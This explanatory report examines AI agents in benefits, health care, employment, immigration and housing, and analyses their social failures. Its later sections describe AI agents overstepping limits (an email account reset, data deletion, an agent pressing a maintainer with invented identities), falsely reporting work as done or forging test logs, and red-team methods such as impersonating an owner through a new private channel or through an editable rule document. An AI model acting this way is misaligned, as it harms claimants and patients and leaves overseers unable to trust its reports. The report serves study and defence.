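# Social failures of AI agents in benefits, health care, employment, immigration and housing

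## Where AI agents handle benefits, care, jobs, immigration and housing

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that plans and takes actions over several steps using tools such as email, databases and online forms. Public agencies, insurers, hospitals, employers and landlords have begun to use such systems in work that determines whether a person gets a payment, a treatment, a job, a legal status or a home. In this report, the deploying body is the organisation that uses the system, and the affected person is the one whose money, care, job, status or home depends on the outcome. Many affected people never interact with the system that handles their case, and some do not know it exists.

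Much of what officials and newspapers call AI in these fields is statistics or decades-old automation, not agents. Readers can infer little from a fault in a fixed rule about how a language model will misread an instruction.

### One renewal, four kinds of system

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, still widely known as food stamps) helps low-income Americans buy groceries. States run it under federal rules. A household must periodically renew its benefits by reporting its income, address and members, with proof such as pay stubs. A caseworker then checks this information against other records and certifies the household for another period.

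A rule-based system applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance, with no language model making decisions. Georgia uses one for this task, according to *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal office that oversees the programme. When an applicant has supplied electronic documents for everything on the form, a software bot copies the information into the state's eligibility system, flags any mismatch with its existing records, and leaves the case for a worker to certify. The same form always produces the same result, but the bot stops if it reaches a letter from an employer that its rules don't cover.

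A predictive model only scores each case on how likely it is to contain a mistake, usually by comparing it with past cases, and workers start with the highest scores. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Newsweek) that Nevada's system assigns such risk scores, but does not describe how the system calculates them.

A chatbot such as Kentucky's answers a household's questions about its benefit amount and the status of its application and documents, but the household still has to renew its benefits itself.

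An AI agent could do most of the renewal. Told to renew Ms Smith's food assistance, it could open the state's website, read her pay stub, fill in the form, notice that her rent has changed, email the landlord for a letter, upload the reply and report that the job is done. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last, with no sequence written in advance. This lets the agent handle an unexpected need, such as the landlord's letter, but also makes its behavior harder to predict.

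Official terms don't separate these systems clearly. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set, which covers both risk scores and language-model agents. An earlier federal framework, from USDA (2024), did exclude tools that only execute rules written by people. States use the term "virtual agent" for telephone and chat systems that may or may not contain a language model, and the memo seldom gives enough detail to tell.

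### Who decides, and whom the agent works for

In decision support, a system prepares or recommends a decision that a person formally makes, as with Georgia's renewal bot. In end-to-end automation, a case goes from application to decision letter with no person involved. Such cases are hard to find in SNAP, whose rules reserve certification for "merit personnel", civil servants whom the state hires under merit rules. Some states do automate single steps. Illinois and New Mexico let bots process a household's periodic report when nothing has changed, and send every other report to a worker. Texas's bot compares SNAP records with death records and, on a perfect match, automatically sends a one-person household a notice of adverse action. This is the most automatic step in the federal memo's list, but the bot follows fixed rules and so does not count as AI under the agency's definition.

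Missouri plans to let its system confirm by itself that someone meets the new work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state told The Beacon (2026), a local news outlet. If the data do not match, a state employee will review the full file before any adverse action. Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *AI for Medicaid Adjudication*, a guide for developers and agencies, recommends a similar split and would prohibit fully automated denials. This split makes sense because a wrong approval costs the programme money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. However, it protects people only if the employee reviews the file properly.

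An agent may also work for either the organization providing a service or the person using it. Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in California, uses a language-model agent named "Angelica" to call members whose Medicaid coverage is due for renewal. It speaks more than 30 languages, answers questions, and books and rebooks appointments with the plan's staff. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes one member, Vanessa Barahona, who at first thought Angelica was a person and renewed in time after the call. The plan introduced Barahona to the reporters, so her story illustrates the service but does not test how well it works. County officials, not Angelica, determine eligibility. The plan earns money for each member who stays enrolled, so on this task its interests mostly match the member's.

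Agents that work for the affected person are mostly general consumer products. In 2026 Propel, which makes an app for people on benefits, asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in SNAP applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* reports that both found the right website and programme, and that Claude Cowork spotted a bank balance that contradicted the form. But they also made errors that matter more in a benefits application than in a grocery order. The test prompt included a phone number with one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits without asking, even though Claude Cowork had noticed the problem. Both also guessed at missing information, some of which affects eligibility, and ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement. Neither completed the form within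 an hour without help. The trial was informal, with only a few runs and no applications submitted, and the products change from month to month, so it gives no error rate.

Propel's follow-up, *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, compares agents with three kinds of human helper: assisters, who explain and prepare; preparers, who are legally responsible for what they submit; and representatives, who act in the applicant's place. Propel would limit agents to the first role. As a warning, it cites a 2015 service in which the maker of the tax software TurboTax named itself as the applicant's representative and faxed SNAP applications to the states. Some arrived as nothing but symbols, and TurboTax's maker shut the service down.

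### What is in use in late 2026

Michigan offers the best-documented example in benefits. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a Senate subcommittee that a new tool, MiCARA, was reviewing SNAP cases before benefits were paid. MiCARA uses AI alongside rule-based indicators to flag possible errors, and an eligibility specialist makes the decision. Knezek reported 17,500 reviews in three months. Accounts differ on how many of those reviews produced the $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the sum to about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 a case, whereas Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or roughly $9 a case. Neither account shows how many of the flags were right, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags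 a case that has no error.

The public record also does not show whether a language model does the reading. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the department told reporters the tool runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for both generative models and older kinds of machine learning. The department also said it does not use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases, which does not rule out a private model. In July the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union filed a records request, in which it complained of "little public discussion" before the tool arrived (ACLU of Michigan, 2026). The group also wants to know whether Michigan obtained federal approval. Under the 2025 memo, states need that approval in advance for AI but need only notify the federal office for the listed kinds of bot.

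Other states have bought risk-scoring software. SAS (2026), a data-analysis company, announced in June that Nevada had chosen its software, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product. SAS says the software helped Nevada's caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says no one has lost or waited for benefits in error as a result, but this is the state's own account of software it chose. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors, and WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) covers objections by members of Congress from the state.

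Benefits agencies are also starting to use language models. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced that it was designing and piloting tools based on Anthropic's model Claude for SNAP caseworkers. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the first steps of an unemployment claim. Both projects support decisions or help with intake, and officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia likewise describe their systems as aids to caseworkers.

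In health care, Angelica, in use since late 2025, is a full AI agent, but it handles coverage rather than treatment. Medicare's WISeR programme is closer to treatment and uses AI in reviewing requests for certain procedures.

The examples from the other three fields are older, and none involves an agent. In employment, a US federal judge in May 2025 let applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim against Workday, alleging that its software screens them out at many employers. The allegation concerns algorithmic scoring and filtering, and the ruling did not decide how the software works. In immigration, the UK Home Office published an evaluation in 2025 of a pilot in which a language model summarised asylum interviews for caseworkers, who still made the decisions. In housing, New York City released a public language-model chatbot that, by March 2024, was wrongly telling landlords they could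 refuse tenants with housing vouchers. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites this error as a warning. The chatbot made no decisions about tenancies, but landlords could act on its answers.

### Why deploying bodies adopt them

Agencies mostly say they use AI because they have too many cases and too few staff. Ho and colleagues trace much of the current experimentation to the pandemic, when state unemployment offices received up to 33 times their normal volume of claims. One state estimated that it needed to at least triple its staff, but it added only 42%. During much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for benefits. States tried fraud detection first, then chatbots, then tools that help adjudicate claims. One agency claimed that its system had learned the state's eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Ho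 and colleagues don't dispute that agencies need help, but they object that hardly anyone has measured whether such tools get cases right.

A change in federal law then made payment errors more expensive for states. The budget act of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act or H.R. 1, raises the states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50 to 75 percent. It also requires most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, and Blake cites a Brookings Institution count that 35 states could owe a share at that year's rates. Maryland, whose rate was 13.64 percent the year before, faced a bill of up to $240 million a year, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). A million-dollar scoring system costs little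 by comparison. Knezek's argument was instead that staff can check only a small number of cases by hand, while the tool could scan all of them.

The error rate that drives this spending counts overpayments and underpayments, most of them honest mistakes. It does not count eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away, which federal reviewers track separately. A state could therefore improve its rate by demanding more proof from everyone, while some people who qualify give up. An accurate tool should find money that households are owed as well as money they should repay, but Michigan's published total does not separate the two, and Nevada's covers only overpayments. The figures released so far therefore cannot show whether either state is wrongly denying people benefits.

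From January 2027 at the latest, many adults under 65 on Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity, or prove an exemption, and must renew every six months instead of yearly. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, surveyed the 43 states affected (counting the District of Columbia) for the health research organisation KFF. Early in 2026, six states intended to use AI to process documents, match data and support staff, and many more were still considering it. Officials in focus groups expected data matching to settle the status of 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees. Staff or software will have to review documents for the rest.

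Missouri, one of the six, already had high staff turnover, a persistent backlog of applications and computer systems that cannot exchange data. Its social services department asked for more than 200 extra workers as well as new software. Angelica cost Kern Family about $370,000, compared with an estimated $2.4 million for the 40 full-time staff it would take to make the same 800,000 calls. The plan reports that nobody lost a job over it. It also reports a renewal rate of 94.9 percent in April 2026, but Angelica's contribution to that rate is unknown because there was no comparable group of members who went without the calls.

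The states themselves worry about the haste. In the survey by Tolbert and colleagues, 29 of the 43 cited lack of time as an obstacle to connecting new sources of data, and officials in the focus groups feared that many of the available products were untested and might not work as described. According to The Beacon, one state told KFF that vendors' AI tools would probably be unable to verify eligibility for gig workers, the medically frail and people who may be homeless. Their work or illness leaves few tidy records, and they have the most trouble supplying missing documents.

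## Social failures: obeying the wrong person, false reports and disproportionate acts

An agent renewing Ms Smith's food assistance makes a factual error if it misreads her pay stub and enters the wrong income. It commits a social failure if it reads everything correctly but sends her whole case file to her landlord when it only needed a letter about the rent. A social failure is an error about people and roles: whom the agent serves, who may instruct it, who may know what, what response is proportionate, or what the agent has told others it did.

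Bias is a pattern of worse results for one group, and it usually shows up only when someone compares many cases, whereas a social failure can happen once, to anyone. Deliberate misuse also differs from social failure, because a person sets out to do harm and the system carries out the plan. A landlord who has an agent send tenants false eviction notices is misusing it, but the agent has made no mistake about whom it works for. If a stranger tricks the agent into sending the same notices, the event is both misuse and a social failure, because the agent has obeyed someone with no authority over it.

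Some errors are both factual and social. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines the records of 900 runs in which three models, all now outdated, worked with files and databases. One recurring fault was replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. For example, a benefits agent that cannot find a claimant called Ana Morales might update the record of Anna Moralez instead. Using the wrong record is a factual error, but the agent has also made a choice that belonged to the caseworker. If its report leaves out the swap, it also gives the caseworker a false account of what happened. It is practical to classify such cases by their remedy. Better name matching would make the mix-up rarer, but only a rule about when to stop and ask would have involved the caseworker.

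### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, published by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in February 2026, is the most detailed account of social failures. The team set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools.

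Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, files that stored its memory between conversations, and a shell, which is a command line for running programs and deleting files. The team did not limit which tools the agents could use, and the agents could rewrite their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. Most of the tests explored what someone other than the owner could get the agent to do.

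The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, which protected the researchers' own computers, but the agents could still affect outsiders. They sent real emails, and Ash posted on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents.

The paper presents eleven main case studies and five more in which the agents resisted. One of the eleven is largely a success. In it, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the same method failed on Mira's machine. No case involves a benefits office, a clinic or a letting agency, so the parallels suggested below for those places are inferences from what happened in the laboratory.

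### Obeying people without authority

Two AI agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands, listed directories and moved files for a researcher who was not their owner, though the requests did not benefit their owner. Another agent, Ash, gave a different non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. The agents mostly refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious.

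Impersonation also worked. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. Ash deleted its own memory and instruction files and handed over administrative access, which amounted to a complete takeover. In a test after the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named man. Several recipients asked about it within minutes.

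A slower attack gave one researcher lasting control over Ash. Ash agreed to keep its rules for running the chat server in an online document that the researcher could edit at any time. After the researcher made some edits, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed several people from the server.

In a letting agency, the likely equivalent is a tenant's former partner posing as the tenant in a message and asking the AI agent to end the tenancy or pay the deposit into a new account. In a benefits office, an uploaded document that the agent was only supposed to read could contain an instruction. Both examples are inferences, and a real office would probably make people log in before they could message the agent, a step that was missing in the laboratory.

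### Private data inside a larger document

For this test, the team gave Jarvis a fictional owner and put the owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical history into ordinary emails. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but when the same person asked for the emails, it handed them over with all of these details included. Nobody was harmed because the data were fictional.

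This failure probably carries over to real offices better than the impersonation does, because it does not need an attacker. Clinics and agencies handle documents that contain both information a recipient may see and information they may not. If a patient asks an agent to prove a hospital visit to her employer, the agent could forward the entire visit note, including the diagnosis, when the employer should receive only the date. This is again an inference, since the test involved a stranger with no right to any of the information.

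### Remedies out of proportion

In the paper's best-known case, a researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After looking for alternatives, it proposed resetting the whole email account, and did so once the researcher had confirmed twice. The reset wiped the owner's local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand, but the email with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

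In another case Ash was at fault, because it had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash deleted names and research descriptions from its memory, revealed what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server, after which it stopped answering people who had no part in the dispute. It did refuse to erase its entire memory file. The owner ended the episode with a single message saying that Ash could stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress left Ash with no point at which it had apologised enough, but they did not test this explanation.

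Agents also used far more resources than a task required. Ash and Flux, told to respond to each other's messages, kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is a small amount, roughly the length of a short novel, but nobody had given them a stopping point. Doug and Mira each kept a growing record of their dealings with a non-owner. Ten emails with large attachments stopped the mail server, and neither agent warned the owner.

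An AI agent has also acted disproportionately outside the laboratory. In a case Anthropic recounts in a 2026 post on its alignment research, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

In a benefits office, a claimant might ask an agent to correct one wrong phone number. An agent without a tool for editing a submitted form could withdraw the application and file a new one, which would fix the number but lose the original filing date. This is an inference, but like the email reset, it involves a reasonable request, a missing tool and a drastic substitute that somebody approves without seeing its consequences.

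One of the eleven cases fits none of these kinds. Quinn's answers on subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai repeatedly broke off with an unexplained error. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider, not to the agent's handling of people. An immigration adviser whose agent was compiling a report on conditions in China could lose part of it in the same way without learning why, though this is again an inference.

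### False completion reports

Ash told the researcher that the secret was gone when it was not, which is a false completion report. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents, defines this as a final report that claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required when the record of its actions does not support that conclusion. An agent that admits it failed has reported faithfully, and somebody can then take over the task.

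The false report did little harm in the laboratory because the owner looked in the mailbox and found the email. A claimant whose agent reports that it has submitted her renewal would have less reason to check, and might learn the truth only when her payments stopped. This too is an inference, but false completion reports are the social failure that has been measured in 2026, in agents newer than Ash.

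In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compared what each agent told the customer with the company's database at the end of the conversation. In one example, the agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those (36 percent of failures, or about 6 percent of all conversations) they told the customer that the job was done. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

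The rate of false reports varied even more by setting. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, 45 to 48 percent of failures came with a false report. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result themselves, the figure was 3 percent. Advani does not claim that the customer's ability to check caused the difference, since only one of the three settings allowed it and that setting differed in other respects. If the pattern holds, it matters a great deal for benefits and health care, where the affected person often cannot see the record that the agent claims to have changed.

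Advani tested whether a second AI model could catch false reports by reading the conversation, and found that it did so poorly. Five models were tried as judges, with several kinds of instructions. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task requirements. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A much simpler program that learned word patterns from labelled examples scored 0.83. If a deploying body could review only a tenth of the conversations, this program would find 72 percent of the false reports, compared with 13 percent for the best AI judge. Half of the program's alarms would be false, and it would need new examples for each new kind of work.

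Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve later models in September, including the Claude 5 family, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked agents to review a collection of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review. Each collection was small enough for every model to read at once, and nothing in the tasks was broken or impossible. The researchers then checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file even if the agent had read only one line of it.

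Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the unread files. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. More than half of all runs ended with a misleading report.

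The researchers had also hidden defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but their users at least knew that the files still needed checking.

Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them long and tedious on purpose, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. These percentages are therefore not the error rate to expect from an agent filling in a benefits form. But much casework does involve reviewing long files. An agent that summarises a patient's 200-page record for an insurer's reviewer, and says that it has read all of it, is doing something close to what the test measured.

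The reason models do this is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of a finished task, because the grader, human or automated, often sees a convincing summary but not the steps behind it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

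### Agents that confirm each other's mistakes

Doug and Mira received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it, but they checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which the email had described as stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support. This mistake did no harm in the laboratory only because the email was fake. If the email had been true, the thief could have reassured them both.

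Agents spread bad rules to each other as well as bad checks. Ash sent Jarvis, unprompted, the link to the rule document that an outsider was editing. In another case, contact between agents helped. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira complied. When the two discussed it, Doug warned that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira agreed to stop.

In large tasks, a main agent now often hands parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to divide work this way led to more complete reviews. But it did not make the agents more honest about incomplete reviews. Depending on the model, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of those reviews. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents'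 claims "without verifying them".

One could infer that, in a clinic, a hospital's agent might ask an insurer's agent whether a treatment is approved. If both agents rely on the same outdated entry, the nurse sees two confirmations that come from a single source.

### What the agents refused

In the first of the remaining three cases of resistance, an agent refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents, whether a researcher put them in coded text, an image or imitation system settings. In the second, another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher described the exercise. In the third, Jarvis, which had already given away private emails, refused to alter the stored copies, even though it was technically able to.

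These refused requests looked like attacks, but most of the successful ones looked like ordinary work, such as listing emails, forwarding a thread or remembering conversations. This is a problem for a benefits office or a letting agency, where harmful requests will usually look routine too. The refusals also don't prove that an agent is safe against a given attack. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded by using the private channel.

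### What the agents lack

Shapira and colleagues trace the failures to three missing capacities. One is a stakeholder model, meaning a stable representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions might affect, and what it owes to each. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or insistent.

The agents also had no adequate model of their own limits. The paper uses a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5 by Reuth Mirsky, one of its co-authors. An agent at level 2 can carry out a well-defined subtask, while one at level 3 can also recognise that a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The agents in the study took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had a level 2 understanding.

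The third gap is that agents lack a reliable private space for deliberation. A model's reasoning may be hidden from outsiders, yet the agent built on it can still leak the content through a file or a message in the wrong channel. Ash said it would reply only by email while posting about the secret in a public Discord channel. A private workspace alone would not have prevented this, because Ash did not keep track of who could read what.

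The paper separates contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The missing tool for deleting an email was a contingent failure. The impersonation was partly contingent, since the team could have written the owner's permanent account number into Ash's instructions. The fundamental problem is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell an order from its owner apart from a sentence in a document that looks like an order. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and that some failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental.

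The diagnosis is plausible but untested, because nobody in the study gave an agent a stakeholder model and measured whether it behaved better. It also puts most of the burden on the agent, though an office can settle some questions of authority with ordinary software. Such software can check a login or keep the agent away from records it does not need, however the model interprets a message (permissions and logs are covered under audits and stop rules). But it cannot easily decide which parts of a medical note an employer should see, or when a remedy has gone far enough. Disclosure and disproportion may therefore be harder problems for a deploying body than impersonation, even though impersonation did the most spectacular damage in the laboratory.

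### How much the laboratory proves

*Agents of Chaos* gives no failure rates, and dividing eleven cases by sixteen would not produce one, because the researchers chose which cases to write up and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They worked like security testers, who need only one successful break-in to prove that a weakness exists. Their findings show that an agent can hand over a Social Security number inside an email, but not whether this would happen once in ten requests or once in ten thousand.

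The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, the team upgraded OpenClaw halfway through, and some agents had full administrator rights, which no sensible agency would grant. This objection weakens the cases of the email reset, the endless background programs and the overloaded mail server. It weakens the disclosure case much less, because Jarvis needed only to read emails and send on their contents, and an office agent would be of little use without those abilities.

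Companies have since replaced both models, and the newer ones may be better at recognising their owners or guarding private data, but the paper cannot show whether they are. The September results show that newer models still falsely report that they have completed tasks, though their makers have released further versions since.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 public problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during everyday work, with no attacker involved. The agent ignored an explicit instruction or limit in 221 of them, destroyed data or code without permission in 134, got around an access restriction in 100, claimed work it had not done in 86 and forged evidence, such as a fake test log, in 53. Some incidents fall into more than one category. These reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate either, because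 nobody knows how many sessions went well, and they include only failures that a user noticed and reported.

In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The agent had open internet access, and some safeguards were switched off. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. In later simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

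The reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected describe tasks closer to office work, and they come from people who could inspect what the agent had done but could still be slow to discover a problem. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud storage and computing for a small dataset, which should have cost about $30. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

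## How a small error becomes material harm

If the charges accrued at a steady rate, a check after one week would have limited the developer's $2,400 bill to about $90. Benefits claimants and hospital patients often cannot check for themselves, so a small error has time to grow.

### The argument in five steps

The case for dealing with agents' errors in the office, and not only in the model, runs as follows:

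1. AI agents make errors about facts, people and roles in tests.
2. They make similar errors in use.
3. Offices turn a system's output into an effect on somebody, often without a fresh decision.
4. Correction often comes after the loss has begun.
5. Deploying bodies therefore have to build containment into the office, so that a wrong output stays small, reversible or without effect until someone has checked it.

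In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on ordinary tasks with no attacker, running each model five times per task. The newest models broke rules much less often than the older ones, but their overall reliability had improved only slightly. These results partly answer two objections to the first premise: that testers went looking for failures, and that newer models may have outgrown them. Some errors remain, which is all the premise requires.

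There is less evidence from real use. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Both are anecdotes, one from coding and one from shopping. Propel's trial is more relevant because it ran on two states' real benefits websites, but nobody lost money. These cases show that such errors happen outside the laboratory but not how often one reaches a claimant's file, so this premise is the weakest.

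Many people lose benefits without any official deciding to end them. The third premise can therefore hold even in a benefits office whose systems only advise and whose staff decide, as is often the case with denials. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* that 44 states have systems that automatically close a Medicaid case on or shortly after the renewal date if no information has arrived. These closures follow a fixed rule and don't involve AI. If an AI agent fails to file a person's renewal, the rule ends their coverage, and no official sees the agent's mistake.

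The warnings, appeals and back payments that the law already provides for are a possible objection to the fourth premise, but they help only if they reach people in time. In fiscal year 2023, states never sent the required notice in 7 percent of cases in which they denied, ended or suspended food assistance, and sent it late in another 4 percent, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. When a Medicaid agency's data suggest that someone no longer qualifies, it must give at least 10 days' warning before closing the case. Brooks and colleagues found that only nine states allow 30 days or more to respond. Even when a back payment arrives, it cannot replace treatment that the patient skipped.

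One objection to this conclusion is that checks take time, and delay also harms people. An office that reviewed every renewal by hand could leave more people without benefits than its agents would. Checks therefore have to focus on outputs that take something away from people and on places where a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. Whether they are worth the delay depends on how many mistakes get through.

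### From error to correction

The path from a mistake to a loss has six stages. The *error* is the agent's wrong output or act, such as a misread income. It enters the *record* when the agent or a worker saves it in the file the office relies on. A *decision* follows, made by a person, by a rule or by default. The *effect* is what changes for the affected person, such as a stopped payment. *Notice* comes when that person learns of the change, which may be long after the office posts a letter. *Correction* reverses the decision and restores what it can.

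Most of the harm builds up between effect and correction, and some of it may outlast the correction. A mistake that someone fixes before it takes effect costs little more than staff time. This gives a simple formula:

people harmed = cases × error rate × share of errors not corrected in time

Suppose an office handles 200,000 renewals, agents make a damaging error in 2 percent of them, and staff or claimants catch 70 percent of those errors in time. The agents make 4,000 errors and people catch 2,800, which leaves 1,200 people harmed. These figures are invented to show how the number of renewals, the error rate and the catch rate each affect the number of people harmed.

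Halving the error rate would cut the number from 1,200 to 600. Raising the share of errors caught from 70 to 85 percent would do the same, and the office controls that share much more directly than it controls the quality of a model it buys. A loss in one rate can also cancel a gain in the other. If a better model makes errors in 1 percent of cases, but the office cuts its reviewers until they catch only 40 percent of those errors, the number is again 1,200.

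The formula is crude because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. When an agent falsely reports that a task is complete, people have a reason not to check it. If half of the 4,000 errors came with such a report, and people caught only 40 percent of those, the number harmed would rise from 1,200 to 1,800. The formula also counts a person who waits two days for a payment the same as one who loses a home.

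### A renewal that never arrived

An applicant's own agent can make the first error outside the office, where no official supervises it. In Propel's trial with food-assistance forms, several small choices by the agents would have made later mistakes harder to notice. Both agents chose paperless communication without asking and entered a wrong phone number, so the agency would have sent no letters and been unable to call. The form also required a Social Security number, which Propel had not supplied. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant had none and would provide it later, while Claude wrote that the applicant had applied for one. In Florida, Claude tried to get past a dropdown menu by running its own code on the page. The page froze, and the testers had to start again.

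The trial ended before the submission step, so it could not have produced a false report that an application had been filed. The following hypothetical case uses real rules.

Ms Smith has Medicaid through the programme's expansion, which covers low-income adults in most states. Her renewal is due on 31 March 2027, and she asks a consumer agent to file it. The agent fills in the form, but the website logs it out before the last page. The agent then tells Ms Smith that it has filed the renewal.

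The state has no record of Ms Smith's renewal, so on 31 March its system closes her case without anyone making a decision. Brooks and colleagues found that agencies in 38 states flag incoming paperwork from any source so that the system does not close a case while the paperwork waits to be processed. This can't help Ms Smith, because the agency received nothing. Forty states send reminders to people who have not yet renewed. She gets one and ignores it because her AI agent has told her that the renewal is done. The closure notice goes to an online inbox that she has never opened.

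In May she spends two days in hospital. She learns that she has no coverage when the bill arrives in early July.

What Ms Smith can recover depends on the date. For 90 days after losing coverage, she could have sent in the missing form without reapplying, though only 27 states tell people this. That period ended in late June, so she must now reapply. Under the old rules, a July application could have covered bills from April onwards if she was eligible then. *OBBBA Slashes Retroactive Coverage for Medicaid Beneficiaries* (McKee and Perkins, 2025) explains that, for applications from January 2027, Congress has cut the retroactive period from three months to one for adults in the expansion group. Her new coverage therefore reaches back only to June. At the average hospital cost of $3,297 a day given in *HR 1 Retroactive Coverage* (Families USA, 2026), she owes $6,594.

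If she had discovered the problem in April, she would probably have lost an afternoon to paperwork. If she had applied in June, her coverage would have been backdated to May and included the hospital stay. The agent's error is the same in each case, but the loss grows each time a deadline passes, so a delay of a few weeks at one point can do more harm than a delay of several months at another.

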